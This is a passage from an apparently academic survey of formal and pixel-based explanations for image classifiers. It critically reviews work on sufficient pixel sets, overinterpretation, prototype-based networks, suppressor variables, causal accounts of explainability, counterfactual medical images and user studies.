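These claims can fail for explanations that only have to work on a masked background. The single-context explanations {a, b} and {c, d} have no pixel in common, yet masking c alone changes the label. An empty intersection therefore does not show that the decision is safe from changes to one pixel. The union of two such explanations may also fail to produce the label. Suppose a classifier of three-pixel pictures labels only 111, 100 and 010 positive. For the picture 111, the first and second pixels are each single-context explanations, but together they give 110, which is negative.

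A complete list avoids these problems, but it may be far too long to read. Shitole and colleagues therefore select three explanations with little overlap and present them in a structured attention graph (SAG). Below each explanation, the graph shows what remains after removing one patch at a time, with the network's confidence at each step.

They tested SAGs on 60 students in three groups. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would assign to the original label with higher confidence. Students averaged 8.6 correct answers with SAGs, 5.4 with heat maps from the I-GOS method, and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give an average of 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) concludes that showing all the explanations is very helpful when there are several.

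The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the students saw only a selection of the explanations and the graphs also contained information about removed patches, which is what the questions were about. Another group saw several explanations without the graph and scored significantly lower than those who also saw the graph, so some of the benefit came from seeing the effect of removing patches. For someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour, that information may matter as much as the number of explanations.

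### Confident labels on scattered pixels

A set of pixels can satisfy every formal condition and still mean nothing to the person who sees it. The best-known evidence is in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). Carter, Jain and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 pictures for minimal sets of pixels that gave a network at least 99% confidence when all other pixels had the average colour. On average, the sets covered less than 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels, and most looked like scattered dots.

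In a related test, they kept exactly 5% of the pixels in each picture. Three kinds of network still labelled 92 to 95% of the pictures correctly, about as many as with the full pictures. Four people who tried the same task on 100 pictures averaged 19.2% correct, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average 9.14% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

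Carter and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful and the networks are at fault, because the networks treat patterns that mean nothing to humans as strong evidence. If they are right, a method that returned more sensible regions would mislead users about how the network works. But as with other heavily masked pictures, the network's response may instead reveal little about its ordinary decisions.

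To show that the patterns are real, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. One of these, a ResNet20, reached 92.49% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 92.52% for networks trained and tested on full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy was 50.25%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the search chose pixels to preserve the label that the original network gave the full picture, and the positions of those pixels may themselves reveal the label. A new network could learn to infer the label from these positions, just as it could learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole in a retraining test.

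Two other results from the same paper suggest that the search exploits peculiarities of individual networks. One ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of its own reduced pictures correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. Networks trained on full pictures did no better than chance on a random 5% of pixels. But there are more than 10^80 ways to choose 50 of 1,024 pixels, and a search can find a combination that one network happens to respond to.

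The evidence for a fault in the network is stronger when the pixels form a recognisable part of the background, because one can then test for the fault on natural pictures, such as a photograph of an empty plate. If the network still labels the picture "pizza", it relies too heavily on plates. If it does so only when 90% of the picture is masked, the fault may never affect an ordinary photograph. When the pixels are scattered dots, no such test is available, so the finding shows only how the network labels masked pictures.

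### Differences between networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered about 5% of the picture for the largest EVA and ConvNext networks and about 25% for Inception-ResNet V2.

The type of network does not determine the size of an explanation. In the earlier ReX experiments, a vision transformer needed about five times as much of the picture as ResNet50. Here, the transformer ViT Large needed 10% of the picture, less than any of the three ResNet152 networks.

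The sets also differed in position. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. The average coefficients between the best networks of each type ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

Part of this disagreement comes from the difference in the sets' sizes. A set covering 5.4% of a picture and one covering 23% cannot have a coefficient above 0.38, even if the larger contains the smaller. Redundant evidence can also contribute, since either of two regions may be sufficient for both networks while ReX shows a different one for each. The low overlap therefore does not prove that the networks rely on different evidence.

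Networks can also assign different labels based on similar evidence. For one photograph, the sets for an EVA and a ConvNext network were very similar, but EVA labeled it "home theater" and ConvNext labeled it "television".

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, and they call such networks "myopic". But they also consider set size an indicator of how well a network copes with masked pictures, and by that measure a small set would be a sign of robustness. EVA's initial training uses masked images, which could help explain its small sets. The EVA and ConvNext networks were also more accurate on the test pictures than the Inception networks, so these results offer little evidence of overfitting.

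The relation between size and errors is also unclear. Kelly and colleagues found that sets for wrong labels were larger by 2.6% of the picture on average, and they propose using size as an additional check on a decision. Carter and colleagues found that sets for wrong labels were smaller. The studies used different networks and search methods, and Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence while Kelly and colleagues required only the label. A hospital that wanted to use size as a warning sign would have to test whether wrong labels have larger or smaller sets with its own network and tool.

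### Is a smaller explanation a better one?

Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, propose size as a robust measure of quality because it shows how much unnecessary information an explanation contains. This makes sense only for comparing sets that meet the same condition on the same network, since without that restriction the empty set would always rank best.

An experiment by Bassan, Eliav and Gur shows what can happen when the sets do not meet the condition equally well. They compared three existing methods with their own, called SST, which trains a network to output a small sufficient set along with each label. They then attacked each ImageNet picture, looking for slight changes outside the set that would alter the label:

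| Method | Average share of the picture | Sets that kept the label under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% |
| SST | 0.46% | 80.88% |
| Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% |
| Gradient search | 78.97% | 90.92% |

The smaller a method's sets were, the less often they worked. This pattern did not hold on handwritten digits, where SST had both the smallest and the most reliable sets, but SST explains a specially trained network, while the other methods explained ordinary ones. Because the changes to the pixels were so small, a high score may also come from the network's own robustness, so the score of the empty set would be a useful control.

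The result also depends on which kind of sufficiency one tests, so a small set may pass one test and fail another. On handwritten digits, the sets from Anchors covered 9% of the picture on average. The label stayed the same in 97.51% of cases under attack and 91.06% with random values, but in only 16.06% with all other pixels set to zero.

The earlier comparison between ReX and other tools avoids some of these problems because it used the same extraction step and mask for every tool. But it still favours ReX, which searches for small sets under that mask. A fairer test would give every method the same number of pixels and measure how often those pixels preserve the label when the rest of the image is filled with values that no method used in its search. A method that relied on a peculiarity of one mask would then lose its advantage.

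Chockler and colleagues themselves argue that ReX's explanations are already so small that reducing them further would not be useful. Kelly and colleagues doubt that sets this small always work as explanations for humans. In the study by Carter and colleagues, people recognised more pictures when they saw more pixels.

Bassan and Katz suggest building explanations from bundles, which are groups of related features, instead of single pixels. Such an explanation has few parts to consider and still guarantees the label, though it may contain more pixels than necessary.

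## From a correct explanation to a justified decision

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a black sheep "cow", and a solver proves that the sheep's pixels guarantee this label whatever the rest of the picture shows. The explanation is correct, but the label is wrong, and the proof doesn't reveal the mistake. To judge whether a decision was justified, people need to recognise what the pixels show and decide whether it is good evidence for the label. They also need the explanation in a form that helps with their task, such as deciding whether to overrule the classifier.

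### Explaining with learned parts instead of pixels

Most people can learn little from a list of 200 pixels, even when it is a correct explanation, because a single pixel means nothing to them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the idea of a guarantee to parts that a network has learned to recognise.

ProtoPNet is a kind of network that compares regions of a picture with prototypes, which are small pieces of training pictures stored as lists of numbers. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of such lists, called latent vectors. The network measures how similar each grid cell is to each prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. It then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these values, using learned weights. To explain the label, it shows the user a fixed number of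 prototypes with the highest similarities.

Soria and colleagues give an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Similarity in picture 1 | Similarity in picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
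| royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Picture 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so its label is "royal". If the network shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the royal beak has a similarity of 8 and no other prototype has a higher similarity. Picture 2 fits this explanation too, but it scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so its label is "emperor".

An abductive latent explanation rules out such cases. It is a condition on the latent features that the picture meets, and every picture that meets it is guaranteed to get the same label. In the example, adding the neck patch is enough. With the royal beak at 8, the neck patch at 3 and no other prototype above 3, "royal" still wins by 95 to 81 in the worst case. The neck patch is evidence for the other species and belongs in the explanation only because it limits how high the unlisted prototypes can be. A user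 who saw the two prototypes side by side would not know this.

Because the scores are weighted sums, one worst case per rival class is enough to check the guarantee, without a solver. Soria and colleagues used this to find out how many of the highest-ranked prototypes a guarantee requires. The table gives averages for six collections of pictures:

| Collection | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
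| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |

They conclude that the ten highest-scoring prototypes are usually not enough, and that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. The averages do not support "nearly all" for every collection. Correctly labelled cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may be enough for many of them. But the main finding is convincing. Moving from pixels to learned parts does not by itself make a guaranteed explanation short, and the researchers admit that explanations of this size are hardly readable.

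A second version of the method also records where in the grid each similarity occurs. It uses the known distances between prototypes to work out what one similarity implies about the others. For birds, it needed about 671 pairs of a grid cell and a prototype when the label was correct, and all 98,000 when the label was wrong.

Soria and colleagues suggest using an explanation's size as a sign of uncertainty. Studies of pixel sets had conflicting results on whether wrong labels have larger explanations, but in this study they did in every collection whose sample included errors. One likely reason is that a wrong label tends to win by a smaller margin, so the explanation must fix more similarities to guarantee that label. In that case, the margin might be an equally good warning, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

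### What a prototype means

Soria and colleagues invented names such as "royal beak" for their example. Training neither uses nor produces these names, and the researchers acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. The proof therefore covers the claim that a certain similarity is 8, but not the claim that the bird has a royal penguin's beak.

The second claim needs its own evidence. The similarity should be high for pictures with such a beak and low for otherwise identical pictures with a different beak. If a prototype comes from a photograph of a beak against snow, it may respond to any orange edge on a white background. The guarantee would still hold, but anyone who read "royal beak" would misunderstand it.

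*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) builds explanations from objects that people recognise. Its tool, UnCLE, uses one model to outline the objects in a picture and an image generator to remove some of them. It then applies existing methods, such as LIME and Anchors, to objects instead of superpixels. This raised the precision of Anchors by an average of 13 percentage points across image, text and mixed tasks.

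An object detector, run on the altered pictures to check the generator, found the intended objects in 98.1% of them. This is good evidence that the generator removed what it was supposed to remove. But as with generated backgrounds, what the generator draws in the gap can affect the label, and the detector does not test for this.

### A pixel that matters but says nothing about the class

Even if people understand an explanation, it can highlight something that is not evidence for the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two inputs, which one can think of as pixels. The signal is s, and the noise is d:

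x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Let s be 1 or −1, depending on the class. The second pixel, x₂, contains only noise, so its value is independent of the class. But the best classifier uses it, because subtracting it from the first pixel removes the noise completely and leaves x₁ − x₂ = s. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.

Suppose that s is 1 and d is −3, so the pixels are −2 and −3. The first pixel alone would suggest class −1, but the difference is 1, and the classifier correctly chooses class 1. If it chooses class 1 whenever the difference is above 0, and class −1 otherwise, the methods and criteria from earlier sections give these results:

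| Method or criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 | −2 for the first pixel, 3 for the second |
| Abductive explanation | both pixels together |
| Contrastive explanations | each pixel alone |
| Complete explanation with masking value 0 | the second pixel alone |

The complete explanation consists of the noise pixel alone. When only that pixel is visible, the difference is 0 − (−3) = 3, which gives class 1. When only that pixel is masked, the difference is −2, which gives class −1. The pixel therefore meets a formal test of sufficiency and necessity, although it carries no information about the class by itself. Restricting the abductive explanation to pairs of values that can occur does not help, because if the first pixel is −2, the noise could be −3 or −1, which belong to different classes.

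Haufe and colleagues analyse a more general case in which the noise in the two pixels can differ, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the second pixel −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of the first. If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, this factor is about −1, so the uninformative pixel gets about as much weight as the informative one.

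In images, suppressors can include lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the one to recognise. *EXACT* (2024) describes a test in which smoothed noise makes background pixels correlate with pixels of the shape that determines the class. A classifier can use the background to estimate the noise on the shape, and explanation methods then highlight the background too. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may still use age to adjust the reading.

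A user can easily misread such an explanation. A doctor who sees the background of a scan highlighted may reject a model that works well. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, may conclude that the model favours one group, but the model may instead use the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

The usual tests of faithfulness do not detect this problem. Removing the second pixel makes the classifier less accurate, so a method that highlights that pixel scores well. Retraining the classifier without the pixel does not change the result, because a classifier given only the first pixel cannot remove the noise.

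### Truth about the model and truth about the world

Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the true class. They report that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and counterfactual explanations all lack it in general. Whether Shapley values have the property can depend on the value function. They conclude that these methods cannot reliably support their intended uses, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering the causes of a disease.

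On the opposing view, an explanation only has to be faithful to the model, so leaving out the second pixel would be a mistake. If that pixel's sensor failed and always returned 0, the classifier would start making errors, and a user who believed the pixel was irrelevant would not expect them.

Both sides can describe the two-pixel classifier correctly because they consider different changes. Changing the noise at its source changes both pixels equally, so the output stays the same. Editing the second pixel in the stored image leaves the first unchanged, so the output changes. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues question whether it is clear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. As with pixel independence, the right kind of change depends on whether the question is about the image file or the patient.

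The association property is also too strict in some cases. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a classifier with three inputs, built from two independent signals and a noise term:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. None of the three inputs is associated with the class on its own, because one signal is uninformative without the other. Read literally, the property would forbid a method from calling any of them important, even though the first two carry the signals. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which also studies suppressors, points out that combinations of variables can contain information that no variable has alone. One could require an association only for groups of inputs, but a method could then call the suppressor in the two-pixel example important again, because the two pixels together determine the class.

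The property is also too weak to identify good reasons, and Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. If most scans with tumours come from one hospital, that hospital's watermark is associated with tumours in the data. It would therefore meet the requirement, although no doctor would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

PatternLocal, a compromise proposed by Gjølbye and colleagues, starts with a linear approximation of the model near one picture, such as the one from LIME. It then uses the training data to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is s, so the first pixel gets a positive score and the second gets 0. PatternLocal uses the model's output rather than the true class because using the true class would explain the task instead of the model. In tests on artificial images with known correct pixels, it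 highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than the other methods.

Here, a score of 0 means that the pixel does not vary with the output, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know how changing that pixel alone affects the output. The correction also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues derive the zero score for x₃ in the three-input example from covariances in the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood around one picture, the inputs vary almost independently, so the method returns roughly the weights it started with.

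In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) makes a broader demand for truth about the world. Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they ignore the true causal model of the system, which would settle their disputes. Such a model consists of equations, like those in Halpern's forest-fire example, and probabilities for outside influences. Karimi lists six questions that people ask: two about the data, two about how the AI model works and two about single decisions. According to two theorems in the paper, the true causal model gives correct answers to all six, and any different causal model gets at least one wrong.

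The second theorem proves less than it seems to, because it follows immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and says they define an ideal, much as statisticians define the best possible classifier although they rarely have access to it.

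The theorem also covers only the case where all six questions must be answered. Someone who asks only whether masking a region changes the label can run the classifier to find out, without a causal model of tumours. Karimi accepts that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's aim, and assigns questions about bias in the environment to a model of the world and questions about the classifier's internal workings to a model of the classifier.

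For a decision about one picture, it is best to state the two claims separately. One can test whether changing these pixels changes the label by running the classifier, but the claim that they show a tumour is about the world and requires medical evidence. If a pixel is a suppressor, the user also needs to know that the classifier uses it to correct another pixel. None of the pixel sets or scores discussed so far contains this information.

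### Definitions that follow from a use

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the intended use should determine the definition. Their example is a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis, the risk factors or what to do next. How much of the model's behaviour the map must cover depends on whether someone is using it to debug the model, audit it or treat a patient.

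*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a certain context and with a certain goal. It also proposes adding correctness to the definition. Halpern's definition already depends on what the person considers possible, but it does not account for the person's goal or whether they understand anything.

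Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their demand into a checklist for research papers:

| Item | Question | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does the paper define its aim precisely, for a particular use and group of people? | The aim is circular or missing. |
| Falsifiable claims | Could an experiment refute the main claim? | The paper relies on axioms without evidence. |
| Faithfulness | Does a test that fits the aim compare the explanation with the model? | The paper presents a picture as proof. |
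| Application | Is there a concrete use? | The paper only says that explanations help trust. |
| Evaluation in context | Have people tried the explanation in its intended setting? | The paper reports only artificial measures. |

Abductive explanations do very well on the second and third items, because a single counterexample refutes such an explanation and a verifier can search for counterexamples. They fail the first item because their definition, although precise, does not specify a user or a task.

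One of the three objections that Moshkovitz and colleagues answer is that foundations are premature, since many current methods are broken and theorems about them would be wasted. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner than theory does. They agree about the short term but think that good foundations save effort later by showing which research directions are unproductive.

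The remaining objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate. Research on explanations has no such sign of progress, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

This is a good reply, but it supports clear measures of success more than formal definitions. If doctors who used a certain heat map caught more of a classifier's mistakes, that would be progress even if nobody could define what the map showed. A definition would then help show why the map worked and when it would stop working. The researchers do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt work that studies the inside of networks for scientific reasons.

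### Counterfactual images in medicine

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* applies formal explanations to a particular task, checking a medical classifier for faults. A user has a scan that the classifier labelled "healthy" and wants to know what small change would make the label "diseased". Explaining "no tumour" with a set of pixels is difficult, so the researchers produce an altered image instead:

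1. They find the image labelled "diseased" that is closest to the scan.
2. They take the pixels that explain its label, according to the tool ReX, and list their brightness values.
3. They place a small rectangle on the scan at the position where those pixels were centred.
4. They move the values inside the rectangle step by step towards the listed values and run the classifier after each step.
5. If the label does not change before the image differs too much from the original, they try a larger rectangle. If it changes, they smooth the edges of the altered area.

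The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all labelled negative. They measured how much they changed each image using LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. Using complete explanations, they changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25, and of 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. Two methods based on image generators needed larger changes. On the skin photographs, the generators succeeded more often once large changes were allowed, but some of their images showed a completely different lesion.

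The researchers argue that a generator makes the result hard to interpret, because one cannot tell whether it reflects the classifier or the generator. In their data, one generator turned different scans into images that closely resembled each other. This supports their argument, since it suggests that the generator had learned a single way to change the label.

The new images are explicitly meant to show how the classifier behaves, not what the disease looks like. If a small patch that looks nothing like a tumour changes the label to "tumour", the method has found a fault in the classifier. Anyone can test the result by running the classifier on the final altered image. This run is necessary because the published algorithm smooths the image after its last check, and smoothing could change the label back.

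The claim that the images come from causal evidence is less convincing. ReX finds pixels that are sufficient in certain positions, but the method keeps only their brightness values and the centre of the region. Brightness values from random pixels of the same diseased image might work just as well. The comparison lacks this control, so it does not show how much the formal explanations contribute.

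It is also unclear what a doctor should conclude about a particular patient. In one example, the classifier missed a real tumour, and a small change to the scan made it answer "tumour". But the method also finds such changes for healthy patients, so finding one does not show that the original label was wrong. The size of the change might be informative, and one could test this by comparing the sizes for correct and incorrect negative labels. The researchers leave to future work whether clinicians find the images useful, so the last item on the checklist is still open.

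### Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to show people explanations and then ask them to predict what the classifier will do with new pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on three collections of pictures, each with 240 participants divided into eight groups. Participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the output than no explanation did.

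That result shows why an experiment needs a group without explanations. If an experiment only compares two kinds of explanation, the better one may still be worse than no explanation. *VisionLogic* (2025) includes such a group in a similar study of explanations based on visual concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested explanations closer to the formal criteria on 18 graduate students. The students saw a picture, its label and an explanation, then judged whether the classifier would give altered versions of the picture the same label. Their yes answers were right 72.0% of the time with sufficient conditions and 63.9% with concept scores. In a second task, they judged whether the label would change. Their yes answers were right 97.0% of the time with counterfactual explanations and 82.8% with scores.

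These results fit the earlier study of Anchors, in which rules helped students more than LIME did. But the evidence is limited. The group was small, no participant worked without an explanation, and the researchers made the test pictures by adding and removing the kinds of objects named in their explanations. The two kinds of explanation also came from different tools, so the form of the explanation may not be the only reason for the difference. The sufficient conditions hold with high probability but lack the exact guarantee of an abductive explanation.

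Predicting a classifier's output is also different from judging whether that output is correct. Someone who has learned that a network labels black sheep as cows can predict the label "cow" perfectly, but has to recognise the sheep to overrule it. A doctor may not be able to tell what a difficult scan shows, and may be using the classifier for that reason.

Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. In one, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Experts can also reject a correct explanation when the model uses a real pattern they do not know about. Haufe and colleagues therefore do not consider human judgement alone a sufficient test of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations help people perform a task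 better, rather than whether people find them plausible.

None of these experiments tested whether a set of pixels with a formal guarantee helps people notice a wrong label. To test this, researchers would show doctors both correctly and incorrectly labelled scans. One group would see only the label, another would also see a guaranteed set of pixels, and a third would see the label with a random set of the same size. The researchers would count separately how often each group accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones. The random set is an important control because people may trust a label more when it comes with any explanation, even a random one.
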